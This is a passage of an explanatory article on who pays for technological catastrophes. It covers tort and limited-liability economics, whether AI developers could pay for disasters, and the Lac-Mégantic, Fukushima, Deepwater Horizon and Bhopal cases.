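# Who bears the cost of technological catastrophe: developer responsibility under competition

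## What does it mean to hold a developer responsible for a catastrophe?

Developer responsibility for technological catastrophe, a subject in law, economics and ethics, concerns what companies that develop dangerous technologies for profit owe to the people those technologies may harm. A company keeps the profit if all goes well, but if a catastrophe follows, it can lose no more than it owns, and victims and taxpayers bear the remaining losses. Most of the evidence on how this works comes from the nuclear power, oil and chemical industries. The current case is frontier AI developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

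### To blame, liable to pay, able to prevent

People who call a company "responsible" for a disaster may mean any of three things. They may mean that it is to blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes blame as a response that may follow the judgment that someone is morally responsible for wrong or bad behaviour. They may mean that the company has to pay, a legal duty that can fall on a party that did nothing wrong. Or they may mean that the company was able to prevent the harm. Only this third sense applies before anything has gone wrong.

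In a small accident, the person at fault is usually also the one who could have prevented it and the one who pays. For example, a driver who hits a parked car while reading his phone could have avoided the collision, and he or his insurer pays for the damage. In a large industrial accident, these can be different parties, as they were at Lac-Mégantic, a town in Quebec.

On the evening of 5 July 2013, an engineer working alone for the Montreal, Maine & Atlantic railway (MMA) parked a train on a slope above the town and left for the night. Its 72 tank cars held 7.7 million litres of crude oil. According to the Quebec Court of Appeal's *Procureur général du Québec c. Compagnie de chemin de fer Canadien Pacifique* (2025), he had set seven hand brakes, which gave about a third of the force needed to hold the train. Air brakes powered by the lead locomotive supplied the rest of the force. After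 that locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut down its engine, and the air pressure slowly leaked away. At about one in the morning, the train began to roll. It derailed near the town centre at 65 miles per hour, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people.

The trial judge blamed the engineer and MMA. MMA had $25 million of liability insurance against damages of about $1.5 billion, according to *Our history* by the Rail Fund, the Canadian body that now compensates victims of crude-oil rail accidents. The railway soon declared bankruptcy. Other companies involved in moving the oil paid into a settlement fund in exchange for release from further claims. Transport Canada's *Minister Garneau is pleased with Lac-Mégantic settlement fund* (2015) puts the fund at $460 million. The federal government contributed C$75 million, according to Thomas's *Transport Canada’s “classified” Lac-Mégantic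 payment*, and the settlement shielded its transport department from suits by victims' families. Canadian Pacific, the larger railway that had taken on the whole shipment and handed the train to MMA, refused to settle and won in court. The Supreme Court of Canada has since declined to hear an appeal, according to Global News' *Lac-Mégantic*.

The engineer could have prevented the Lac-Mégantic derailment by setting more brakes. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Lac-Mégantic runaway train and derailment investigation summary* puts the number needed at between 17 and 26. But the investigators also found failures by the railway, MMA, and by the federal transport department. Eight months before the derailment, MMA had repaired the locomotive with an epoxy-like material that was too weak for the job, because a standard repair cost more and took longer. It had also trained and supervised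 its staff poorly in securing trains. The transport department knew that MMA carried an elevated level of risk, yet its regional office did not audit the railway's safety management system until 2010, eight years after it was developed. Sturdier tank cars would have reduced the damage.

The Transportation Safety Board of Canada counted 18 causes and contributing factors. The trial judge, whose findings the Quebec Court of Appeal upheld, named the actions of MMA and its employee as the sole cause. Both can be right, because a judge deciding who must pay looks for the fault that directly produced the injury, while safety investigators look for every point at which somebody could have stopped the accident. MMA was at fault and could have prevented the derailment, but it could not pay. Most of the money came from parties whom the trial judge's finding on cause would have cleared.

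### Externalities, torts and damages

Economists call this problem an externality, a cost that an activity imposes on people who have no say in it and are not compensated. Law professor Gabriel Weil gave Filan an example in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*. OpenAI sells a product to a customer, and the product injures a third party when the customer uses it. The price does not reflect the risk to the third party, so OpenAI and the customer have too little reason to reduce that risk. A government can tax an externality, which suits harms like air pollution that are spread thinly over many people. When the harm falls heavily on identifiable victims, they can sue.

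Such suits enforce tort liability, the duty to pay for harm wrongfully caused to others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* describes several ways tort law differs from criminal law. The injured person, not the state, brings the case and has to show only that the claim is more probably true than not, a lower bar than proof beyond reasonable doubt. Any money awarded goes to the victim. Nearly everywhere, the parties settle the great majority of cases before trial.

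Courts apply one of two basic rules. Under negligence, an injurer pays only for harm that reasonable care would have prevented. The test is what a reasonable person would have done, so good intentions are no defence. In the leading English case, neighbours warned a farmer that his hayrick might catch fire by itself. He tried to reduce the danger, made it worse, and burned down some cottages next door. The court accepted that he had done his best but still held him liable. Under strict liability, the injurer pays for the harm he causes whether or not he took care. Negligence is the usual rule, according to *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005), a survey of the economics of the subject. Courts keep strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities, such as the use of explosives.

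The money a liable party pays is called damages. Compensatory damages are meant to leave the victim as well off as if the injury had never happened. Punitive damages are added to punish or deter. They are very rare outside the United States, and American courts generally require malice or recklessness before awarding them. There is also a purely economic argument for damages above the harm done. If victims can trace pollution to its source only one time in four, a polluter who pays exactly the harm in each proven case pays, on average, for only a quarter of the harm he causes. Setting damages at four times the harm would correct this.

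Tort law is a poor way to compensate victims, as the American jurist Oliver Wendell Holmes complained in 1881. Shavell cites later estimates that every dollar reaching a victim costs a dollar or more in legal and other expenses. If compensation were the only aim, it would be cheaper for everyone to insure themselves. Holmes thought tort liability was better justified as a way to hold people responsible for the damage they cause and to deter them from creating dangers. Economists have focused almost entirely on deterrence. In their view, liability is worth its cost largely because of what it leads companies to do before an accident.

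### Why paying for harm should produce care

The economic model is short. Suppose that a firm can spend money on precautions and that an accident, if it comes, does a fixed amount of harm to strangers. The total cost to society is

x + p(x)H

Here x is the firm's spending on care, including the money value of effort, and H is the harm an accident would do, measured in money. The probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, but each additional dollar reduces it by less than the last. Multiplying the probability by the harm gives the expected harm, p(x)H, which is the average yearly cost of accidents over a very long run.

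A firm that spends nothing on care leaves the expected harm high, while one that spends without limit wastes money on tiny reductions in risk. The best level of care for society, written x\*, is the level at which one more dollar of precaution would reduce expected harm by exactly one dollar.

Under strict liability, the firm pays x for its precautions and H whenever an accident happens, so its expected cost is x + p(x)H, the same as society's. It therefore has an incentive to minimize that total without being told which precautions to take. In his interview with Filan, Weil regards this as the main advantage of liability for AI, because neither he nor the government knows which steps would make an advanced system safe. Liability leaves that to the companies, which have most of the expertise.

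A hypothetical firm's technology carries a 1% chance each year of an accident that would do $500 billion of harm. A precaution costing $1 billion a year would halve that chance.

| | Without the precaution | With the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on care, x | $0 | $1 billion a year |
| Chance of an accident, p(x) | 1% a year | 0.5% a year |
| Expected harm, p(x)H | $5 billion a year | $2.5 billion a year |
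| Total, x + p(x)H | $5 billion a year | $3.5 billion a year |

The precaution costs $1 billion a year and reduces expected harm by $2.5 billion a year (0.5% of $500 billion). A firm that must pay for all the harm it causes therefore gains $1.5 billion a year by taking it, and so does society. Under Shavell's general test, a yes-or-no precaution is worth taking if it costs less than the reduction in the probability of harm multiplied by the size of that harm. The numbers in this example are made up, and later sections change one at a time to see when the firm stops taking the precaution.

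Negligence can also lead to the same level of care. Suppose a court requires the $1 billion precaution as reasonable care. A firm will take the precaution, because it would otherwise be liable and face $5 billion a year in expected damages. Once it has spent the $1 billion, it owes nothing if an accident happens anyway.

Under strict liability a court needs only to measure the harm, but under negligence it must also work out the best level of care and observe what the firm actually did, which is hard for a new technology. Strict liability shifts the need for this knowledge to the firm, and a firm that badly underestimates p(x) will take too little care under either rule.

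A second difference is whether the firm has a reason to stop an activity that costs society more than it is worth. Under negligence the careful firm pays $1 billion a year, but its activity costs society $3.5 billion because victims bear the remaining 0.5% risk. Suppose the technology brings benefits of $2 billion a year, all of which the firm collects. Under negligence the firm carries on and makes $1 billion a year, while society loses $1.5 billion. Under strict liability the firm would shut the activity down or find a safer way to run it. Shavell shows that this excess activity matters more when the expected harm remaining after proper care is larger. Negligence has the same weakness with anything else that courts find hard to write into a standard of care, and Shavell's later dictionary entry, *liability for accidents* (2008), gives research and development as an example. Shavell also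 explains in *The Optimal Level of Corporate Liability* that if a firm pays for all the harm it does, as under strict liability, its prices tend to include that cost, and customers buy less of what is dangerous.

Most firms would buy liability insurance rather than meet a large claim out of their own cash, and their incentive to be careful then depends on what the insurer can check. If the insurer can check whether the invented firm has taken its precaution, a fair premium for full cover is $2.5 billion a year with it and $5 billion without it, so the firm still saves money by being careful. If the insurer cannot check, the premium is the same either way, and a fully insured firm gains $1 billion a year by dropping the precaution. This is moral hazard, the weaker motive to take care when others will bear the losses. The usual response is partial cover, which leaves the firm with some of the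 loss and therefore some reason to avoid it.

Governments once worried enough about moral hazard that several countries delayed the sale of liability insurance for decades, and the Soviet Union did not allow it at all. Shavell concludes that in the basic models liability insurance does more good than harm, because victims receive full compensation regardless of how much cover the injurer buys. He adds that the argument needs changing when the injurer cannot pay for all the harm.

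### Assumptions that a catastrophe strains

That exception points to the first of the model's four assumptions, which is that the injurer can pay. MMA's insurance came to less than 2% of the estimated damages. A party is called judgment-proof if its assets are too small to cover the damages it could owe. Shavell considers this a substantial problem because firms often cause harm that far exceeds their assets. Such a firm has too little incentive to take care or to limit its risky activity. Limited liability adds to the problem by capping shareholders' losses at what they invested.

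The model also assumes that victims can prove who caused the harm. At Lac-Mégantic, no one disputed the physical cause, yet the suit against Canadian Pacific still took a trial of just over 60 days, with 55 witnesses and 13 expert reports, and the claimants lost. Causation may be harder to prove with AI, because one company may train a model, a second may adapt it to a particular task and a third may sell it. Weil told Filan that a victim could potentially sue all three, but a court would still have to decide what each had done and which liability rule applied to it. But if courts loosen the requirement of proof, a firm that must pay for harm it did not cause may abandon worthwhile production.

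Liability also requires that someone be left to sue and that a court be left to hear the case, which may not hold in the worst outcomes people discuss for AI. Weil calls harms "practically non-compensable" when no one could bring the suit or collect the judgment. He includes human extinction, disruption severe enough to stop the legal system from working, and harm that is merely too large for any company or insurer to cover. A million deaths would leave plenty of claimants and perhaps working courts, but the award would bankrupt the company and most of it would go unpaid. In all these cases, the threat of liability gives the developer little or no reason to take care beforehand.

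The last assumption is that rivals do not gain from the firm's caution. The model includes only one firm, so it does not account for a competitor that skips the $1 billion precaution and reaches the market first.

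## How does limited liability change the risks a company takes?

Limited liability means that the victims of an accident can claim a company's assets but not those of its shareholders. Someone who buys $1,000 of shares can lose no more than $1,000, however much harm the company does. This makes it much easier for companies to raise money. It also means that when a company risks a disaster whose damage would far exceed its assets, other people bear part of that risk.

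### Why shareholders have this protection

Large companies raise money from thousands of people who take no part in running them. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020) lists the reasons economists give for limiting these investors' liability. Shareholders who can lose only their stake have less need to watch the managers, and they can spread their savings across many companies. Without this protection, a person with a few shares in each of a hundred companies could lose her house because of the conduct of any one of them.

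According to Hansmann and Kraakman's *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts*, lawyers generally acknowledge that limited liability encourages excessive risk-taking, but usually accept this as a necessary drawback of raising capital efficiently.

Limited liability is easier to defend to a bank than to an accident victim. A bank can study a risky company before lending to it, then charge more interest or take collateral, but the people who live beside the company's plant can't do either.

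### What accident victims get in a bankruptcy

When a company owes more than it owns, a bankruptcy court divides what is left. Lenders with collateral come first, up to the value of the property that secures their loans. Under American law, the costs of the bankruptcy and some unpaid wages and taxes come next. Accident victims usually come after that, in the same group as suppliers and ordinary bondholders, and everyone in the group receives the same fraction of their claim. Shareholders come last and typically get nothing.

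Suppose that the invented firm owns $20 billion and has no debts when it causes its $500 billion accident. Even if the victims get all of it, they receive four cents for each dollar of harm. Suppose instead that a year earlier the firm had borrowed $8 billion against its property and paid the money to its shareholders as a dividend. The lender is repaid first, and the victims receive 2.4 cents. A company can therefore make itself less able to pay through ordinary borrowing, without hiding anything. Courts can reverse some payments to shareholders, mainly those that leave a company insolvent or are meant to cheat its creditors, but a firm that has not yet had its accident looks solvent.

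The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has repeatedly been one of the unpaid creditors. Under a 1980 law called Superfund, the agency can make polluters pay for cleaning up toxic sites, which costs an average of $43 million per site. Akey and Appel mention three claims in the billions: $4.8 billion against Lyondell Chemical, $3.6 billion against Asarco and $2.1 billion against Chemtura. All three companies filed for bankruptcy, and the agency recovered only a fraction of each claim.

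Defenders of limited liability sometimes reply that uncompensated victims are hard to find, because insurers and lenders stop companies from taking risks they could not pay for. The three Superfund cases and Lac-Mégantic are counterexamples, but a handful of cases cannot show how common the problem is.

### Shavell's model of a firm that cannot pay

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed how being judgment-proof, or unable to pay in full, changes a firm's behaviour before any accident. In his simplest case, a person with $30,000 may cause $100,000 of harm. He would lose $30,000 in such an accident, the same as if the harm were only $30,000, so he has no reason to treat the larger accident as worse.

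The same point carries over to the basic model of care, in which the total cost to society is x + p(x)H. If the firm's assets, A, are smaller than the harm, H, its own expected cost under strict liability is only

x + p(x)A

If a firm's assets equal a tenth of the harm it could cause, a dollar of precaution that reduces expected harm by a dollar saves the firm only ten cents, so it spends much less on precaution than would be best for society. Shavell shows that a firm takes no care if its assets are below a threshold, and that above it, the firm's care rises with its assets.

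The invented firm, with its $20 billion in assets, is an extreme case. Without the $1 billion precaution, it has a 1% chance each year of losing $20 billion, an expected loss of $0.2 billion. The precaution cuts the chance to 0.5% and the expected loss to $0.1 billion. Because that saves the firm only $0.1 billion a year, a tenth of what the precaution costs, the firm skips it, and society is $1.5 billion a year worse off. A firm would need more than $200 billion in assets to gain from the precaution, since half a percent of $200 billion is $1 billion.

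A negligence rule gives a firm with limited liability a stronger reason to be careful than strict liability does. The precaution removes the firm's liability completely under negligence, but only halves the chance of losing everything under strict liability. Under negligence, the precaution is therefore worth 1% of the firm's assets, and it pays for itself if those assets exceed $100 billion.

| Firm's assets | Yearly saving from the $1 billion precaution, strict liability | Yearly saving, negligence |
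|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $0.1 billion | $0.2 billion |
| $100 billion | $0.5 billion | $1 billion |
| $150 billion | $0.75 billion | $1.5 billion |
| $200 billion | $1 billion | $2 billion |
| $500 billion | $2.5 billion | $5 billion |

A firm with $150 billion would skip the precaution under strict liability and take it under negligence. Shavell proves more generally that under strict liability, a firm's care rises gradually with its assets and reaches the best level only when the firm could pay for the whole harm. Under negligence, care jumps to the best level before the firm's assets reach that amount. But a very poor firm behaves the same under both rules, because it would rather risk its few assets than pay for the precaution.

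Negligence has this advantage only if the court knows which precaution to require. Shavell also assumed that care takes effort rather than money. *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, a later analysis, finds that when care costs money, strict liability leads to greater care than negligence, which reverses his ranking. Money spent on precautions is money that victims can no longer collect, so care is slightly cheaper for a firm that might go bankrupt. This lowers the invented firm's $200 billion threshold only to $199 billion and leaves its $100 billion threshold unchanged.

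A firm that can lose no more than its assets may also keep running an activity that does more harm than good. Suppose again that the technology earns the firm $2 billion a year, too little to justify running it if the firm had to pay for all the harm. The firm with $20 billion skips the precaution, expects to lose $0.2 billion a year in accidents and keeps $1.8 billion. Society loses $3 billion a year, the $5 billion of expected harm less the $2 billion benefit. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million of assets, which may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of losses because its penalty cannot exceed $100 million.

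The companies least able to pay for a disaster are also the least likely to insure against one voluntarily. If the man with $30,000 bought insurance for the full $100,000, 70% of his premium would cover harm he would never have had to pay for himself. For the invented firm, the share is 96%. Shavell finds that a firm that cares only about its average result will not buy liability insurance when its assets are smaller than the harm, and that a firm that dislikes risk will buy it only if its assets are above some critical level.

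### Moving hazardous work into a smaller company

A rich company can end up in the same position by choice. Suppose a company with $600 billion of assets runs the dangerous technology itself. It could pay for the whole accident, so it takes the precaution, which saves it $2.5 billion a year. If it instead moves the technology into a subsidiary, a separate company that it owns, and gives the subsidiary $20 billion, the technology is just as dangerous. But as a shareholder with limited liability, the parent company can now lose at most $20 billion, so the precaution saves it only $0.1 billion a year.

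In a research grant proposal, Rausser described how hazardous industries responded when legislators or courts imposed liability for accidents. Large firms that had combined dangerous processes with their other operations moved those processes into subsidiaries, or stopped doing the work and bought what they needed from outside suppliers. He said that these subsidiaries and suppliers typically had little capital, and that they fully expected to go bankrupt if an accident happened. Rausser wrote this to justify funding a study, so it is not a research finding.

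Companies can also separate themselves from liability for harm they have already done. The law firm Skadden advises clients with large potential claims from past business to consider moving those claims into a separate entity and selling it to a specialist buyer. Several industrial companies have done so recently. The buyers are typically well funded, so victims do not necessarily lose from the sale, but they may if the company transfers too little money with the claims.

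Victims can ask a court to ignore the legal separation between a subsidiary and its parent and make the parent pay, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil. They seldom have grounds. As Akey and Appel explain, American courts generally require an abuse of the corporate form, such as fraud or a failure to keep the two companies' affairs properly separate. A parent can appoint the subsidiary's directors, set its targets and approve its large investments without becoming liable for its debts. Plaintiffs often argue that the parent gave the subsidiary too little money, but Macey and Mitts, whom Akey and Appel cite, found that this argument rarely, if ever, succeeds on its own.

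The usual case for limited liability is weak for a parent company. Thousands of passive investors would struggle to watch the managers, but a parent chooses its subsidiary's managers and in many cases created the subsidiary. Akey and Appel trace this point to the legal scholars Easterbrook and Fischel, who used it to explain why courts sometimes make corporate owners pay, but not individual shareholders.

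### Evidence from small firms and polluters

If the theory is right, stronger liability should push dangerous work into small companies. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, looked for this effect in the United States between 1967 and 1980. They studied hazards that cause disease long after exposure, such as dangerous substances at work. Damages for such diseases can be huge, and a company has years to reorganize before anybody falls ill. Their regressions linked changes in liability rules in the early 1970s to substantial shifts in the rate at which small corporations entered risky sectors. They took this as a sign that larger companies were spinning off hazardous work. But small firms enter an industry for many reasons, and a count of new firms does not show who set them up or why.

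Later work supports only part of Ringleb and Wiggins's account. In *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, Alberini and Austin (2002) compared American states that imposed strict liability on polluters with states that did not, using state totals of unintended pollution releases from 1987 to 1995. In the states with strict liability, smaller firms were associated with more releases, which suggests that small firms there may have specialized in the riskier processes. But the number of small firms had not necessarily grown. So dangerous work may move to firms that cannot pay for accidents, even without the wave of new small companies that Ringleb and Wiggins described.

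The best evidence on parent companies comes from a change in the law that affected only some of them. Under Superfund, a company that "operates" a toxic site must pay to clean it up, but Congress did not say when a parent counts as an operator. Appeals courts in some regions held that a parent could be liable if it controlled its subsidiary, or merely had the power to, while courts in other regions held it liable only if a court could pierce the corporate veil. In 1998 the Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Bestfoods* that a parent was liable as an operator only if it had run the polluting site itself. The ruling gave parents new protection in the first group of regions and changed little in the second.

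In a 2021 study in the *Journal of Finance*, Akey and Appel used this difference as a natural experiment. Their data covered 6,953 parent companies from 1994 to 2003, with an average of 2.8 plants each. About half of the plants were in regions where parents gained protection. They compared plants with the same parent, and plants that released the same chemicals, across the two groups of regions. They focused on ground pollution, the main target of Superfund clean-ups.

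In the five years after the ruling, plants whose parents had gained protection increased their ground pollution by 5% to 9% relative to the others. Among plants with publicly traded parents, the increase was about 17%. Plants with no parent company showed no increase, which makes a regional cause, such as the local economy, less likely. Akey and Appel also found similar increases for chemicals that harm people.

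The plants cut back by 15% to 17% on changes to equipment and production processes that reduce pollution. Output and employment did not change measurably, so higher production does not explain the increase in pollution. The effect was concentrated in subsidiaries with weaker finances, where the parent's protection was most likely to matter. It was also concentrated among parents that were close to financial distress or already had environmental liabilities, and among companies whose executives gained more from volatile share prices. This is the pattern to expect if managers skip precautions when somebody else will pay for the damage.

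Parent companies already had considerable protection before 1998, and the ruling only extended it. Most subsidiaries could also expect to pay for their own clean-ups. This may explain why the increase was only 5% to 9%, even though a firm in the theory abandons a precaution altogether. The study also measured slow pollution, not the risk of a single enormous accident. In the model, a firm has less incentive to take care the further the harm exceeds its assets, so the effect should be larger for a catastrophe, but there have been too few industrial catastrophes to test this in the same way.

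By contrast, the 2008 *Apex Oil* ruling made it harder for American companies to escape certain clean-up duties through bankruptcy, which left less money for their lenders. *Environmental Liabilities, Creditors, and Corporate Pollution* (2022) reports that bond prices fell, borrowing became more expensive, and pollution declined among financially troubled companies that released the chemicals concerned. Lenders who stood to lose money had a reason to press these companies to pollute less.

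Not all the evidence supports this. Economists have a broader theory that companies near failure take bigger gambles because their owners have little left to lose. Akey and Appel consider their results consistent with this theory, but they also list several studies that found otherwise. One of these, *Growing Out of Trouble?* (Gormley and Matsa, 2010), examined how companies respond to the risk of large liabilities. One possible explanation is that a manager whose career depends on the company wants it to survive, even when its shareholders would do better by gambling.

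### Could AI developers pay?

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, tested the theory on AI developers to find out whether insurance could make them more careful. He examined whether each company could survive an unexpected liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Trout works for an AI insurance firm, which did not fund the research.

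| Company | Yearly revenue, as of mid-2025 | Value of the company | Trout's view of a $20 billion liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon | Hundreds of billions each | Low trillions each | Extremely unlikely to exceed what they could pay |
| OpenAI | $13 billion (projected for 2025) | $300 billion | Uncertain; it lacked the cash but might raise it |
| Anthropic | About $2 billion | About $60 billion | Probably insolvent, unless investors put in more |
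| xAI | $0.1 billion (late 2024) | $80 billion | Safer than the other start-ups |
| Mistral | About $30 million | About $6 billion | Probably insolvent |

The start-ups were vulnerable because they owned little that a court could sell. Most of their value lay in algorithms, brands and their staff's knowledge. Employees can leave, and California, where many of them work, does not enforce agreements that stop them from joining a competitor. Trout considered xAI safer partly because it controlled a large supercomputer and partly because Elon Musk, the world's richest man, backed it. Musk's backing is a weaker reason than it looks because limited liability protects him like any other shareholder, so victims could not reach his fortune unless he chose to put more of it into the company.

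Trout concluded that pressures such as the race for market share and the overconfidence of young companies were at least as important as inability to pay. He had expected inability to pay to be the industry's main problem, as he had argued in earlier work.

The leading start-ups have grown considerably since then. In September 2026, OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Reuters' *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation* (2026). By the end of July, Anthropic's revenue was running at a yearly rate of more than $65 billion, according to a source quoted in Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion* (2026). At that rate, a $20 billion liability would equal less than four months of Anthropic's revenue. Not all of that revenue is profit,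 but Trout's doubts about whether these two companies could survive such a liability are much less persuasive than they were in 2025.

At a valuation of $1.4 trillion, OpenAI would have less than that amount available to pay victims of a catastrophe. The valuation is the price investors agree to pay for each new share, multiplied by the total number of shares in the company. A $30 billion share sale would raise cash equal to about 2% of the valuation. The rest is what investors think the company's future profits are worth today, and a catastrophe would lower that estimate because customers might leave, governments might suspend the product, and engineers might take jobs elsewhere.

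A company that owes more in damages than it is worth would struggle to pay them by selling more shares. Suppose that after a disaster its business is worth $300 billion and it owes victims $500 billion. Anyone who invests another $10 billion is mostly paying the victims, and gets little or nothing in return. A bankruptcy court could instead keep the business running and give the victims ownership of it. They would then receive whatever it was still worth, which might be a large sum, but less than its value before the disaster.

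Trout's division between giants and start-ups is much less reassuring if the harm reaches $500 billion. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars, so the harm could equal or exceed everything one of them owned. Much of that property is data centres, which might sell badly just after an AI disaster. The most profitable of these companies might still pay over many years, but the start-ups could do so only if their businesses kept most of their value. Victims of an OpenAI or Anthropic model could not automatically claim from Microsoft or Amazon, which hold large stakes in the start-ups but, as shareholders, have limited liability too.

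If insurers can add only $20 billion, Trout's figure, to what a company could pay, insurance will do little about a shortfall of hundreds of billions. But that does not make the shortfall unimportant. To support his conclusion, Trout asks whether Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents. He thinks not, and infers that something other than inability to pay must be driving their behaviour.

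Shavell's model gives the same answer for a different reason. Raising the invented firm's assets from $20 billion to $80 billion increases the yearly value of the precaution to the firm from $0.1 billion to $0.4 billion, but the precaution costs $1 billion, so the firm still skips it. Altman and Musk might therefore ignore the extra cash because it is far too small relative to the harm at stake, and the thought experiment cannot distinguish this explanation from Trout's.

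Trout's better objection is that Shavell's model counts only what a company owns now, while owners also care about future profits, which a catastrophe could destroy. Suppose the invented firm's shareholders would lose a company worth $1.4 trillion. Cutting the chance of this by half a percentage point is worth $7 billion a year to them, so they would want the $1 billion precaution even if the firm had almost no cash. At Anthropic's mid-2025 value of $60 billion, the same precaution would be worth only $0.3 billion, so they would not want it. A high valuation can therefore give a company a reason to take care without giving it the means to pay. That reason disappears if the company expects to survive the disaster largely intact. It also weakens if the high valuation depends on investors expecting the company to beat its rivals, and the precaution would slow it down.

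## Who has paid for past technological disasters?

The 2011 accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant cost several times what its owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), was worth, and the Japanese government has kept the company in business, mostly with interest-free money. BP itself paid for most of its 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. Union Carbide settled the claims from the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal, in India, for about a seventh of what the Indian government had demanded. American oil companies have left more than 100,000 unplugged wells for the public to clean up. Audits, court records and company accounts show fairly well where the money came from in each case.

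### Fukushima

Japanese law makes the operator of a nuclear plant liable for accident damage without proof of fault and with no upper limit. This is close to the strict liability of the economic model. In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at three of TEPCO's reactors, and tens of thousands of people had to leave their homes.

In 2016, a joint committee of TEPCO and the economy ministry estimated the cost of the Fukushima nuclear disaster at ¥22 trillion, according to The Japan Times' *Former Tepco executives ordered to pay ¥13 trillion to company over Fukushima* (2022), which reports on a shareholder suit for that amount. The estimate comprised ¥8 trillion for dismantling the plant, ¥8 trillion for compensation, and ¥6 trillion for decontamination and waste storage. Claims Journal (2022) converted the total to about $150 billion. Guava News' *Fukushima Nuclear Accident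 Estimated to Cost ¥23.4 Trillion* (2026) gives a newer total, but it is only a brief summary of an opinion article.

TEPCO had paid about ¥11.6 trillion in compensation by April 2025, including some of the cost of decontamination, according to its *Records of Applications and Payouts for compensation of Nuclear Damage* (2025). The state initially provided nearly all of this money. TEPCO received ¥188.9 billion under an indemnity contract with the government, according to its *Financial Assistance from the Nuclear Damage Compensation and Decommissioning Facilitation Corporation* (2026). The Facilitation Corporation, a state-backed fund, had supplied another ¥11.5 trillion by March 2026, according to Japan IR. In 2012 the fund also bought a majority of TEPCO's voting shares.

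TEPCO calls the fund's money "grants", while newspapers usually call it interest-free loans. The government borrows to supply the fund, and TEPCO and other power companies repay it indirectly through yearly contributions. The government had not recovered about ¥8 trillion of the ¥13.5 trillion issued when RNA News reported on the Board of Audit, which audits Japan's public spending.

In 2013 the Board expected the government to need up to 31 years to recover ¥5 trillion in aid, according to The Japan Times' *Taxpayers take note* (2013). By 2022 the ceiling on aid had risen to ¥13.5 trillion and the worst-case recovery time to 42 years, while TEPCO's required repayments had fallen from ¥70 billion a year to ¥40 billion, VOA reported. At that rate, TEPCO alone would need more than three centuries to repay ¥13.5 trillion. The timetable therefore depends on other money, including contributions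 from power companies that had no part in the accident and may pass the cost on to their customers.

Even if the aid is repaid in full, taxpayers still pay the interest. According to The Asahi Shimbun's *Study*, the Board estimated this interest at ¥218.2 billion, assuming the government could borrow at 0.1%. At 1%, it would be roughly ten times as much.

### Deepwater Horizon

In April 2010, a BP well blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. The explosions killed 11 workers, and oil flowed into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days.

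The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 required the company responsible for an offshore spill to pay the whole cost of removing the oil, but capped its liability for other damage, such as fishermen's lost income, at $75 million. The cap did not limit fines, and it did not apply to a company that had been grossly negligent or had broken federal safety rules. BP said in 2010 that it would not rely on the cap. The federal government later proved gross negligence in court, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. and Five Gulf States Reach Historic Settlement with BP*.

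BP's settlement with the federal government and five states was worth more than $20 billion. It included a $5.5 billion penalty for water pollution and, according to the US ocean agency NOAA (2015), $8.1 billion for damage to natural resources. A judge gave final approval in April 2016, six years after the spill (Facing South, *BP can push Gulf disaster settlement costs onto taxpayers*, 2016).

A few months later, BP put the total cost of the disaster at $61.6 billion, or $44 billion after tax deductions, according to Claims Journal (2016). The deductions reduced BP's taxes by $17.6 billion. BP's total includes fines as well as compensation, but excludes payments by other companies and harm that nobody paid for.

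### Bhopal

On the night of 2 December 1984, toxic gas escaped from a chemical factory in Bhopal. Union Carbide, an American corporation, held 50.9% of the shares in the Indian company that owned the factory. The Indian government took over the victims' right to sue and went to court in New York, but the judge sent the case back to India. The government then demanded about $3.3 billion. In February 1989, Union Carbide agreed to pay $470 million to end all claims, according to the Supreme Court of India's *Union of India v. Union Carbide Corporation* (2023).

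The court had approved the settlement because thousands of destitute victims needed money at once. A larger award would also have been hard to collect. The Indian subsidiary had assets of only about 1 billion rupees, against a settlement of 7.5 billion, so India would have had to seek the rest through American courts. Those courts might have refused because Indian law imposed a stricter form of liability than American law.

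The settlement rested on rough estimates of the number of victims, and some were far too low:

| | Estimate behind the settlement | Later official count |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 3,000 | 5,295 |
| Temporary disabilities | 20,000 | 35,455 |
| Minor injuries | 50,000 | 527,894 |

In 2010, the government asked the Supreme Court to make Union Carbide pay more. By 2022 it was claiming between 122 and 140 billion rupees, including 49.5 billion for its own spending on relief and rehabilitation.

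The court refused in March 2023 because the government had not alleged fraud, which the court considered the only ground for undoing the settlement. The judges also denied that the money had run short. Interest and a stronger dollar had increased the fund, and victims had received more than 30 billion rupees in two rounds. The original estimates had been too high for permanent disabilities and too low mainly for minor injuries, where the government itself had widened the group it compensated. An earlier ruling had ordered the government to cover any shortfall and to insure about 100,000 people who might fall ill later. The government never bought the insurance, and the court called this failure gross negligence.

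An official in charge of compensation had found that victims received nearly six times what road accident victims would get. But a fund can pay every award on an official scale without covering the harm. By October 2022, 573,485 victims had been recognised, according to Chemistry World's *Indian supreme court ruling effectively ends Bhopal compensation claims from Dow*. Divided equally among them, $470 million is about $820 each, before interest. The Leaflet reported that survivors' organisations condemned the ruling. Dow, which bought Union Carbide in 2001, argues in its *Government of India Curative Petition* that it has no connection to the disaster.

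### Abandoned oil and gas wells

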